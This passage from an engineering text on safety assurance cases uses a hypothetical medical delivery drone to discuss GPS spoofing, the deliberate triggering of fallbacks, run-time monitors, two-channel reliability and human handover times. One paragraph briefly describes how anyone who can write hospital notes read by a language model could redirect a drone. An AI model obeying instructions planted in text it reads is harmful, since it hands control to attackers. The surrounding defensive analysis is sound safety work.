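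The assurance case can instead state what it assumes an attacker can do, and then limit the harm from each attack. Accidental wrong positions cause about one injury per 100,000 flights if the drones fly on. If an attacker could spoof all 40 drones at once without the drones noticing, one attack every 100 days would double the number of injuries. If the drones noticed every time and landed by camera at surveyed sites, it would take an attack every day to double it. A reviewer can judge whether daily attacks on a medical delivery service are plausible much more easily than whether the true rate is 10 or 20 per 100,000.

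### Ways of compromising an input

| Method | Example for the drone | How it may look on board |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming: noise drowns out a signal | The receiver loses its position, and the radio link to the pilots may fail too | Usually obvious at once |
| Spoofing: false signals imitate genuine ones | The receiver reports a position that the attacker chose | Often normal |
| Altered scene: someone changes what a camera or lidar sees | The camera software takes a marked roof for a landmark in another street | A confident answer |
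| Tampered data or update: someone changes a map, training data or software before it reaches the vehicle | The map shows a landing site where there is a playground | Every drone has the same error |
| Forged command: someone without authority issues an instruction | The drone receives an order to land in a field | A routine order |

IATA, the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, as a greater safety risk than jamming because crews notice jamming immediately (*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026).

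An attacker who tampers with an update needs no transmitter near the drones and can also affect those still on the ground. Systems that read text have a further weakness. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that anyone who can influence what an AI agent reads can steer its interpretation, and that this takes less effort than deceiving a human colleague. If the delivery service used a language model to turn hospital notes into destinations, anyone able to write a note could try to redirect a drone.

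### How common interference is

Satellite interference is well documented because aircraft record much of it automatically. IATA counted 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025 (a provisional figure), up from 28.1 in 2021. The count does not depend on pilot reports, but it covers only lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

Counts of spoofing are less reliable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recorded about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article. The summary also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times the reported one, or about 300,000. In the United States, the FAA lacks the tools to detect interference as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it, according to *Air Travel Communications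 Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The risk varies greatly by location. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that Russian jamming and spoofing disrupted nearly 123,000 flights from January to April 2025, and more than 27 per cent of flights in the region in April (GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025)). Jamming is fairly uncommon in the Netherlands, but IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that about 50 aircraft had GPS problems for some 20 minutes on 9 November 2026, and that seven flights bound for Schiphol used other systems and landed safely. An airliner can wait out a disruption of that length, but the delivery drone has only 8 minutes of reserve.

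Interference rates can also change within days. According to the shipping analysts Windward, interference disrupted more than 1,100 ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, as the war with Iran began. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another shipping data firm, saw daily incidents rise from 350 to 672 by 2 March. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports both figures. On 12 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours (JMIC, 2026). A safety case that used January's rate would have been wrong by March, even if that rate had been measured carefully.

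### Triggering the fallback on purpose

In July 2023, the group Safe Street Rebel urged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis. Mission Local explained that the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency, so a car with a cone on its hood stopped and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. KQED reported dozens of cases over a few months. According to Fortune (2023), the video that spread the idea presented it as something anyone could do and circulated shortly before a state hearing on expanding the service.

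Stopping for cones is a sensible rule, and Waymo's later trouble in freeway work zones shows the danger of not responding to them. But San Francisco activists used the rule to stop robotaxis by putting cones on their hoods. Cones seldom land there by accident, so a hazard analysis limited to accidents would have put the frequency near zero. Activists needed only a cone and a few seconds to stop a car, and somebody then had to go to it. Waymo called the protest vandalism, and the group said it chose empty cars so that nobody would be hurt (KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*). But an empty car can still block an ambulance, as the city found in the 2025 blackout.

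A better test for cones might have helped a little. As a car drives forward, a cone in the road gets closer and a cone on the hood does not, but a stopped car would have to move to detect this difference, possibly with a person standing beside it.

Interference with satellite navigation can make an aircraft's ground proximity system cause harm, or lead crews to switch it off. A false satellite position can make the system order the crew to pull up when the ground is far below. EASA (2026) says airlines should report rapid climbs made in response to such warnings without coordination with air traffic control. Ignoring the warnings is also dangerous. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a pilot who said that crews sometimes silence them, and the president of the international pilots' federation fears that crews will stop trusting them.

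If every drone landed immediately when its sources conflicted, an attacker with one transmitter could bring down all 40 and perhaps collect the medicines. Each attack would cause an expected 0.04 injuries, or 0.004 if the drones landed by camera at surveyed sites. The assurance case therefore has to show that the fallback is acceptable when somebody triggers it deliberately, repeatedly and at the worst moment.

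### Defences and the claims they support

| Defence | What the case may claim | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The message came from the holder of a key, and nobody changed it on the way | The attacker replays a genuine message or steals the key |
| Check against physics | The position has not moved faster than the drone can fly | A slow drift |
| Comparison with an unrelated source | The attacker has to deceive both | The two sources share a hidden dependence |
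| Limit on influence | One input can move the drone only a set distance off its route | An error within the limit |
| Staged loss of trust | A weak suspicion has only a small effect | The attacker keeps the drone in an early stage |
| Conditions for restoring trust | The drone does not return to a false source just because the alarm stops | The drone flies longer without a good source |

Authentication works best where the service controls both ends, as with its own commands, maps and updates. The drone can reject any map without a valid signature, though a signed map may still contain a surveyor's mistake. Satellite signals are harder to authenticate. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reports that the vast majority of receivers do not yet support authentication, and that attackers can record genuine signals and replay them.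 Todd Humphreys says in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that the built-in GPS receivers in today's aircraft can use only the original civilian signal, which is easy to imitate.

Data sources that look unrelated are often linked. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) describes how the radar, radios, clocks and speed logs on many ships take data from the satellite receiver, often without needing it for their main function. Developers can look for such links by feeding a false position to the receiver on a test bench and watching which other instruments change.

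Other drones are not an independent source of position data if the same transmitter reaches them. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated an attacker who slowly shifts the positions of a whole formation by the same amount. The distances between the drones stay the same, so a check that compares positions with measured distances does not detect the shift. One published check of this kind flagged 1.7 per cent of the attacks, below its set false alarm rate of 5 per cent. In another simulation, eight drones drifted about 10 metres without triggering an alarm from any autopilot.

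With independent position references on four of the eight drones, the software could locate all eight to within 0.4 metres. The references must also be independent of each other, because detection fell from 100 to 17 per cent when they shared 10 per cent of their failures.

The raw signals may contain a clue that the positions lack. Satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals reach a small formation as practically flat waves, while a nearby transmitter's waves are curved. A drone q metres from the centre of the formation receives the signal late by an amount equivalent to

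q² / (2d)

metres of travel, where d is the distance to the transmitter. For q = 45 and d = 5,000, this is 0.2 metres. The attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot remove the curve. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, tested this in simulation with 16 drones. Their check detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of 10-second periods in straight flight, and in all of them during a turn with precise receivers. An earlier countermeasure managed at most 5 per cent. The method needs a formation that knows its own shape to about 10 centimetres, so it would not help medical drones flying alone across a town.

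### A slow drift to 120 metres

Suppose someone shifts the drone's satellite position reading by 0.5 metres per second, so that after four minutes it is 120 metres from the camera's estimate. The drone follows the false position, and its instruments show it on its route while it drifts further to one side.

The jump detector, like the earlier jump check, misses a slow drift. It raises an alarm only if the satellite position moves at least 30 metres more or less in one second than expected from the drone's speed.

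An accumulated-difference check keeps a running score for each of the four compass directions. Every second, it takes the difference in metres between the satellite and camera positions in each direction, subtracts an allowance of 10 and adds the result to that direction's score, which never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when any score reaches 100. The allowance and alarm threshold are invented, and the table leaves out random error.

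| Seconds | Difference | Jump detector | Accumulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 m | Silent | 0 |
| 34 | 17 m | Silent | 53 |
| 40 | 20 m | Silent | 105, alarm |
| 240 | 120 m | Silent | 12,155 |

The alarm comes when the position is 20 metres off instead of 120. A plain limit of 34 metres on the difference would take a little over a minute to raise the alarm. With random errors of the sizes given earlier, independent from one second to the next, the accumulated check would raise a false alarm on about 1 flight in 18,000. Real errors can persist for several seconds. If a tall building reflects the satellite signals and shifts the position by 20 metres for 10 seconds, the score also reaches 100.

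Accumulating evidence of spoofing takes time. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, propose watching for sudden changes in a learned controller's estimate of how well the flight is going. This method detected gradual spoofing more accurately than the conventional checks they compared it with. It may be worth testing in a service that already uses such a controller, but the assurance case would have to explain why an attacker could not also influence the controller.

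Faster drifts move the drone further before the alarm. At 10 metres per second, the check takes 5 seconds and the error reaches 50 metres. At 29 metres per second, just under the jump detector's limit, the error reaches 87 metres in 3 seconds. The claim that the checks catch spoofing within 20 metres would therefore be true only for slow drifts. A limit on the satellite receiver's influence is easier to defend. Whatever the alarms do, the software never lets the receiver steer the drone more than 30 metres from the route, as measured by the camera.

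That limit is only as good as the camera's estimate, which can drift too. Park and Yoo derive how much an attacker gains from this in the formation study. If the reference drifts by up to γ metres per second over a flight of T seconds, developers have to tolerate a difference of γT to avoid false alarms. An attack of v metres per second that starts at time s, in the same direction as the drift, partly cancels it, so the difference exceeds the limit only if

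v(T − s) − γT > γT.

The attacker can therefore move the position by up to 2γT, twice the reference's own worst drift, before this type of check responds. For a camera estimate that drifts by 2 centimetres per second over a 10-minute flight, that is 24 metres, plus random error. An accumulated check can do better by detecting a change in the drift, unless the attack begins when the drift does. An assurance case could use the 24 metres to set the width of the corridor in which the drone needs safe ground below.

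The drone still cannot identify which source is wrong, but the early alarm lets it start a fallback while it is close to its route.

The software can reduce its trust in stages. At a score of 50, it might stop using the satellite position to correct the inertial sensors, and at 100 it would stop using the satellite position altogether. Random error alone would trigger the milder response on roughly one flight in six, which is acceptable because little changes. Slowing down would be a riskier early response, because at 10 metres per second, as in the strong headwind, the drone's reserve no longer reaches the furthest landing site. An attacker who kept the score just high enough to slow the drone could run down its battery without ever triggering the main alarm.

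### Trusting a source again

When the attacker in the example switches off the transmitter, the satellite position jumps 120 metres back to the correct value, and only then does the jump detector raise an alarm. Park and Yoo saw the same thing in a simulated drone, whose autopilot ignored the gradual drift and reacted when the false signal ended abruptly. Software that relied on this detector alone would start to treat the satellite receiver as unreliable just when it became usable again.

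Silence is no better as a test, since the attacker controls when the alarm stops. The drone should resume using its satellite receiver only if all of these hold:

- The satellite position has agreed with the camera for a set time, such as two minutes, while the drone turned and changed speed.
- The software has restarted its inertial calculation from a position recorded well before the score began to rise, because the false signal may have corrupted everything since.
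- The source has not already lost and regained trust on the same flight.

A satellite receiver may need time to recover after interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases, and EASA asks airlines to report receivers that do not recover within a reasonable time. For a drone with 8 minutes of reserve, the simplest rule is to stop using satellite navigation until the drone has landed and a technician has checked it. This rule disrupts the service little as long as false alarms are rare.

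Authorities also restore trust in stages. Qatar ordered all vessels in its waters to stop on 4 October 2025 because of "GPS technical failures". It let commercial vessels move again two days later and kept an evening ban on other vessels until 9 October, according to the law firm HFW. The delay gave officials time to see whether the fault returned, but days of restricted traffic are a serious disruption if an attacker can cause them with little effort.

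### Joining the safety and security arguments

Different teams often write the safety and security cases, so each case can assume something the other has not shown. The California DMV instead requires the safety case for an automated vehicle to include evidence of cybersecurity, alongside evidence about faults, AI and operations. Its definition of cybersecurity includes the communications and remote assistance systems, so the safety case has to cover messages forged to look as if they came from a remote assistant.

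The security standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, was published in 2021. It requires manufacturers to produce a cybersecurity case, identify threats, and rate the damage that each could do to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They must also rate how feasible each attack is, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. A "low" feasibility rating is not a probability and can't be added to a failure rate, so the two analyses have to connect through their assumptions. The security team treats accidents that the safety team has identified, such as hard braking at speed, as possible effects of an attack, and the safety team treats the attacks that the security team has identified as possible causes of those accidents.

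The drone service could organise its own case in the same way.

| Shared assumption | Use in the safety argument | Task for the security argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can deceive the satellite receiver and the camera together | Treats their agreement as evidence of a correct position | Show who could reach each of them, and how |
| The map on board is the one the service surveyed | Supports the 0.0001 risk of landing by camera | Show that the drone rejects unsigned or outdated maps |
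| A pilot can always order a landing | Counts on it in an emergency | Show that identity checks cannot lock the pilot out |
| Few drones start the fallback at the same time | Limits how many drones each site must hold | Estimate how many drones an attacker could trigger at once |

The assumption about the pilot can make the two teams disagree. Blocking all commands after several failed identity checks protects the drone against an intruder, but an attacker could then lock out the real pilot by failing the checks on purpose. Neither team can settle this alone, because the answer depends on whether a forged command is more dangerous than a missing one.

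Conclusions that share an assumption also have to be withdrawn together when it fails. Dykstra recommends linking each conclusion to its assumptions, withdrawing it when one of them fails, and measuring how long that takes. If the drone service reviewed reports of interference once a week, it could make about 2,800 flights after someone started spoofing signals over the town. Using its own drones as detectors would be faster. For example, the service could suspend the assumption that nobody is spoofing signals when three drones in different parts of town raise the alarm within a minute. But an attacker could then also stop the fleet by faking alarms, so the drones' alarm messages need authentication as well.

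## Designing what the system does instead

After an alarm, the drone may be unable to rely on its normal position estimate and need a fallback, which is what a system does when it is not allowed to use its normal output. A factory press needs only an emergency stop, but a system that must keep operating needs several fallbacks, because a mild one is enough for most problems and drastic ones have dangers of their own.

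Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) grade the possible responses in their safety case templates. A system can correct its course briefly, continue with reduced speed and capability, halt in a state from which it can resume, or abort the operation. The table applies the same idea to the drone. Figures not given earlier are invented.

| Fallback | Starts when | Needs | Can last | Ends with |
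|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with tighter limits: slow to 5 metres per second | Satellite and camera positions conflict | A working camera and safe ground below | 30 seconds in total per flight | Agreement between the sources, or another fallback |
| Drop what needs the missing answer: fly without satellite navigation | The satellite position drifts, and the inertial sensors support the camera | A camera that can follow the route | The rest of the flight | A normal landing and a check by a technician |
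| Use a simpler controller: hold height and heading | The AI navigation software stops giving a position | Inertial and height sensors | About a minute | Recovery of the software, or a landing |
| Go to a prepared place: land by camera at a surveyed site | The position may be wrong | Enough battery, and a camera that can find the site | Up to 8 minutes | Collection by a technician |
| Stop: land at once | The drone cannot reach or find a site | Ground with few people on it | Under a minute | Somebody securing the drone |

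A drone that loses a motor should go straight to the fallback in the last row. Each of the other fallbacks can fail, so each needs another to switch to. Resuming normal flight needs its own condition, and Hawkins and colleagues treat starting autonomous operation while still outside the system's domain as an error that should never happen.

Tighter limits make the system less dependent on detecting wrong answers. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report published by the UK's nuclear regulator, describes systems in which every possible output is harmless, for example because a valve physically cannot open beyond a certain flow, so nobody has to judge whether the AI component is right. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe in such a system, so the case must also explain why the AI is worth using.

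### Two controllers and a switch

Simplex, also known as run-time assurance, is a standard design for moving from normal operation to a fallback. A complex controller, which may use AI, normally runs the system. A simple controller can do much less, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A switch checks the system's state many times a second and gives control to the simple controller when the state reaches a set limit.

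In the drone, the AI software would choose the path and speed, while the simple controller could only brake, hover, follow a stored path and land. The assurance case then has to show that the switch acts in time, and that the simple controller can keep the drone safe from every state in which it might take over. It does not have to show that the AI software is always right.

Adelard warns that a conventional replacement for an AI component is often unavailable, because developers who could write one would have used it instead of AI. A simple controller avoids this problem only if its task is easier than the AI component's. Landing a drone is easier than delivering a parcel with it, but even stopping a car safely may require recognising what is behind it.

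Adelard's design surrounds the AI component with monitors of its inputs, internal state and outputs. It also defines three regions. The operational envelope covers the conditions expected in normal service, the effective region is where the supplier knows the component works well, and the safe region is where the system remains safe. Ideally the envelope lies inside both other regions. How the system recovers depends on which region it has left.

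| Region | Drone example | Recovery path |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | Normal flight | None needed |
| Outside the envelope, but safe and effective | A gust pushes the drone 20 metres off its route | The AI software steers back by itself |
| Safe but no longer effective | The camera loses its landmarks over empty fields | A monitor starts a fallback, with some time to spare |
| Effective but no longer safe | The drone knows its position but is heading for a rescue helicopter | A monitor intervenes immediately |

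The boundaries of an AI component's effective region are less clear in practice. Adelard notes that the component can still fail on unusual inputs inside that region, and advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data.

### How early the switch must act

A switch that waits until the drone reaches a forbidden area is too late. Suppose the drone is flying towards one at speed v. The monitor takes a time t₁ to detect the problem, the switch takes a time t₂ to change controllers, and the simple controller then brakes at a rate a. If the position may be wrong by a distance e, the switch must act when the distance remaining is at least

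v × (t₁ + t₂) + v² / (2a) + e.

The table uses the 5-second detection limit from the monitor's claims, with invented values for the rest.

| Part of the margin | At 20 metres per second | At 10 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 5 seconds | 100 m | 50 m |
| Switching, 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 5 m |
| Braking at 4 metres per second squared | 50 m | 12.5 m |
| Position error | 30 m | 30 m |
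| Total | 190 m | 97.5 m |

The drone covers part of this distance before the alarm, so the monitor must start checking for problems at least 190 metres out. The drone uses more than half of this margin during detection. Detecting the problem in 1 second would shorten the margin by 80 metres, while doubling the braking strength would shorten it by only 25.

The calculation assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed until the simple controller takes over, but a faulty AI component might accelerate it. At 2 metres per second squared for 5.5 seconds, the drone would reach 31 metres per second and need a margin of 290 metres, 100 metres more than at constant speed. A speed limit in conventional software, which the AI component cannot override, removes the need for this extra distance.

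The same calculation explains part of the Tempe crash. The one-second pause before braking added 20 metres to the roughly 42 the Uber car needed to stop. To stop in time, the software would have had to detect the emergency about three seconds before impact, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before.

The margin for a landing is measured in time. Suppose the descent takes 40 seconds and the nearest site is 5 kilometres away. Detection, switching and descent take 45.5 of the 480 seconds of battery reserve, and the flight to the site takes most of the rest.

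| Headwind | Flight to the site | Time left for milder fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 s | 184 s |
| 5 metres per second | 333 s | 101 s |
| 8 metres per second | 417 s | 18 s |

In the strongest of these winds, the drone cannot wait 60 seconds for a pilot's answer and still reach the site. The software has to recalculate the latest departure time throughout the flight. The descent also lowers the wind limit in the original battery argument from about 9.5 to 8.5 metres per second, so adding a fallback can invalidate a claim elsewhere in the case.

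A larger margin can make a system less safe. If a hospital's landing pad is 150 metres from a forbidden area, a drone approaching the pad at 20 metres per second would trigger the fallback every time. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards among the reasons an argument of this kind can fail, because needless recovery actions may endanger the wider system. Slowing the drone to 10 metres per second on the approach solves the problem in this case.

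### What the switch can see

A switch that compares the drone's position with a map offers no protection if the position is wrong. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies this as the main difficulty in guarding AI systems. Conventional software can check a planned action against a model of the surroundings, but in a self-driving car an AI component usually builds that model. If that component misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same model will miss the pedestrian too.

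A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this, but its interventions are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose AI software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. They suggest a layer between the two, also using AI, that would have changed lanes earlier. Nobody could prove this layer reliable, but the assurance case does not rely on it for safety, only to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

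Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. Even an imperfect limitation system can prevent many disruptive shutdowns.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several simple guards for different conditions. In dense traffic, a car could use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could slow down and use longer-range cameras with conventional image processing. The component that recognises the conditions and chooses the guard also needs strong evidence that it works.

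For the drone, the guard could use a height sensor, a clock and the battery gauge, none of which depends on the satellite receiver. These would be enough to enforce the 30-second limit and the latest departure time, but not to keep the drone out of a forbidden area. For that, the guard needs an independent source of position, or a margin around the area wide enough to cover the worst position error.

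### How much a simple second channel adds

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed shutting down. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

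If two complex systems each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, engineers cannot assume that both fail on only 1 in a million, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for designs like Sizewell's, with a complex channel A and a simple channel B. They use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. The argument has four steps:

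1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. B's faults, if any, exist before the demand arrives, so they do not affect whether A fails on it. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If pA is the probability that A fails on a demand and pB is the probability that B is imperfect, then

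P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

The result requires the system to have a safe state that either channel can bring it to. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a short account of the method, adds that something must detect A's dangerous failures perfectly. The channels must also share as little as possible. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for failures that affect both, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must do, and suggest a value of 0.00001. This is also the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. It doubles the total to about 0.00002. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the total only to 0.000011, because the shared failures remain.

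A second channel gives no protection against a mistaken requirement if it is built to meet the same one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check software against its specification. They trace the failures to mistakes in the safety requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

The probabilities are uncertain, and an assessor's doubts about A may increase doubts about B. Littlewood and Rushby report a later result that allows for this by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.0001, and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 0.0001, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00000001.

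It is harder to justify pB = 0.01. Littlewood and Rushby admit that engineers had no experience of estimating such a probability, though they considered 0.01 very cautious. Formal proof helps, but it only shows that the software matches its specification. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain that a long run of successful tests is consistent with both a perfect channel and one that fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even infinitely many successes add no confidence that the channel is perfect.

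They propose a weaker claim, that B is "quasi-perfect", which means that its failure probability is below some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB,

where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Suppose the drones' fallback faces 0.4 demands a day, or 730 in five years. For a 99 per cent chance of no failure in that time, ε must be about 0.000014. With the same pA and pB as before, the bound is 0.000024. Successful tests can support this claim, but tests alone would take over 200,000 demands without a failure to show such a small ε with 95 per cent confidence.

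### When the switch does harm

The drone does not meet the safe-state condition, because every landing carries some risk. For systems that must keep operating, Littlewood and Rushby extend their result by using the simple channel as a monitor that takes the complex one out of service. Something else must then replace the lost function, and the monitor introduces the danger of intervening when nothing is wrong.

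On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection, so it reset the system even though the roll rates were real. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped. The drone's jump check could make the same mistake in a violent gust.

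Precautions against false alarms can also block genuine ones. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not send its commands. Another unit detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that unit's warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, and say they themselves would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

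### Choosing for the place and the moment

Hawkins and colleagues call the plan for operating outside the domain a minimum risk strategy. They model it on spacecraft safe modes, and it can be a set of behaviours rather than a single action. A satellite in safe mode can wait for instructions because sunlight renews its power and there is usually nothing close enough to hit. A drone can't wait as long, because it would run out of power and fall after 8 minutes.

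An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise, but Hawkins and colleagues say it must not endanger other vessels while in a safe mode, so it may have to stop short of the surface. In their example of a drone blown out to sea, the drone has to recognise that it is over water before it can choose anything better than landing.

The delivery drone's best option also changes along its route.

| Place | State | Sensible fallback |
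|---|---|---|
| Streets, 3 km from a site | The camera works | Fly to the site |
| Empty fields | Any | Land at once, because the risk is 0.0001, the same as at a site |
| A crowded market | The camera has failed | Fly straight on with the inertial sensors until past the crowd, then land |
| The sea | No radio contact | Turn back if the wind allows, otherwise come down away from boats |

Developers can only plan for conditions they have thought of, so Hawkins and colleagues expect some systems to need general principles for choosing what to do. They also ask developers to record which risks the people affected would accept, since those people are often not the ones who decide.

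### What a prepared landing site is worth

Landing by camera at a surveyed site carries a risk of 0.0001, which lowers the drone's break-even chance of a wrong position from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. After an alarm from the image check, the chance of a wrong position is 4.5 per cent. That was too low to justify an immediate landing, but it is now high enough that the drone should go to the site. The table compares the rules by expected injuries to bystanders per 100,000 flights.

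| Rule | Landings at a site | Flights that continue with a wrong position | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never divert | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Divert if the image check raises an alarm | 2,093 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Divert only if both checks raise an alarm | 185 | 14.5 | 0.16 |

With immediate landings, the best rule led to 0.33 injuries. Acting on the image check alone is now better than that, but waiting for both alarms is better still. If the jump check does not also raise an alarm, the chance of a wrong position falls to 0.5 per cent, and the drone should fly on. The jump check cannot detect a slow drift, however, so in that case the lack of a second alarm is not evidence that the position is right, and the image check's alarm is enough to justify diverting.

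Including the risk to the patient changes the calculation again. If a failed delivery seriously harms the patient with probability 0.002, as assumed earlier, the break-even point for diverting rises to 0.0021 / 0.012, or 17.5 per cent, and one alarm no longer justifies diverting. If couriers could complete nine out of ten diverted deliveries in time, the break-even point would fall to 2.5 per cent, and the drone should divert after one alarm. The service should therefore choose landing sites that couriers can reach quickly.

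All of this depends on the figure of 0.0001, which holds only if the camera deserves the trust placed in it. The assurance case needs evidence for four claims:

- The drone can find the site without the position that is in doubt. If its inertial position drifts by 0.2 metres per second, it could be 50 metres off after a 5-kilometre flight, so the camera must recognise the site from that far to one side.
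- The cause of the alarm has not disabled the camera as well. The image check responds to unfamiliar images, and low sun or snow could also hide the landing marker.
- The site is free. A survey cannot show that nobody has parked there since, so the camera has to check for people and obstacles before the descent, and the site needs room for every drone that might arrive.
- The camera software refuses to land when it cannot recognise the site.

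The last claim matters most. After one alarm, flying on has a risk of 0.00045. If the camera sometimes fails to find the site and the drone lands wherever it is, at a risk of 0.001, diverting is still safer for bystanders as long as this happens on fewer than 39 per cent of diversions. But if the camera confidently directs the drone to the wrong place, at a risk of 0.01, the limit is only 3.6 per cent. About 80 test landings without such a mistake would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below this limit, provided the tests take place in the conditions that set off the alarm.

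## Handing authority to people

The drone can fly to a surveyed site and land without help, but many assurance cases rely on a person at this point. Engineers call the transfer of authority from the machine to a person, or back, a handover. It works as a fallback only if the person can finish acting before harm occurs:

time until harm > time to detect + alert + understand + decide + act.

The table applies this test to the drone. The pilot's 60 seconds cover the last three steps. The alert time and the division of the 60 seconds among those steps are invented.

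| Step | Time | Distance flown at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: the monitor raises an alarm | 5 s | 100 m |
| Alert: the request reaches a free pilot | 2 s | 40 m |
| Understand: the pilot studies the camera picture and the map | 40 s | 800 m |
| Decide: the pilot chooses what to do | 10 s | 200 m |
| Act: the pilot sends a command and the drone responds | 10 s | 200 m |
| Total | 67 s | 1,340 m |

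Suppose a false position is taking the drone towards a forbidden area 1 kilometre ahead. The drone gets there in 50 seconds, so the handover fails the test even when both pilots are free. If the drone slows to 5 metres per second after the alarm, it covers only 410 metres before the pilot's command takes effect. But when its sources conflict, it may fly like this for only 30 seconds. The drone should therefore set off for a landing site while the pilot is still studying the request. The pilot can then cancel the diversion or choose a better site, and if no answer comes, the drone continues to the site it has already chosen.

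### How long people take

Most measurements come from car drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. It counts takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Its data include a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases and a set of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers.

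Other studies looked at handovers without an emergency, or at what happens after the driver's first input. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the car until the car prompted them to take over. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range of their results. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator, either at regular intervals or depending on how long the driver had looked away from the road. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, reports how long those drivers took to steer steadily again.

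| What the researchers timed | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request to first input | 520 cases in the meta-analysis | 2.72 s on average; study means from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| Request to first input | 1,143 takeovers in real cars | 1.14 s on average; manufacturers' means from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
| Resuming control | Simulator, no emergency | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| Steering steadily again | Simulator, 70 mph | 35 to 40 s |

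A driver can touch the wheel within three seconds and still steer badly for another 30 seconds. Hawkins and colleagues therefore use a figure of about 35 seconds, and ask developers to consider how long the operator needs to understand the situation as well as to react.

Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times typically have a long tail of people who need much more time than the mean, so an assurance case should use a high percentile. Takeover times also vary with driving conditions. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

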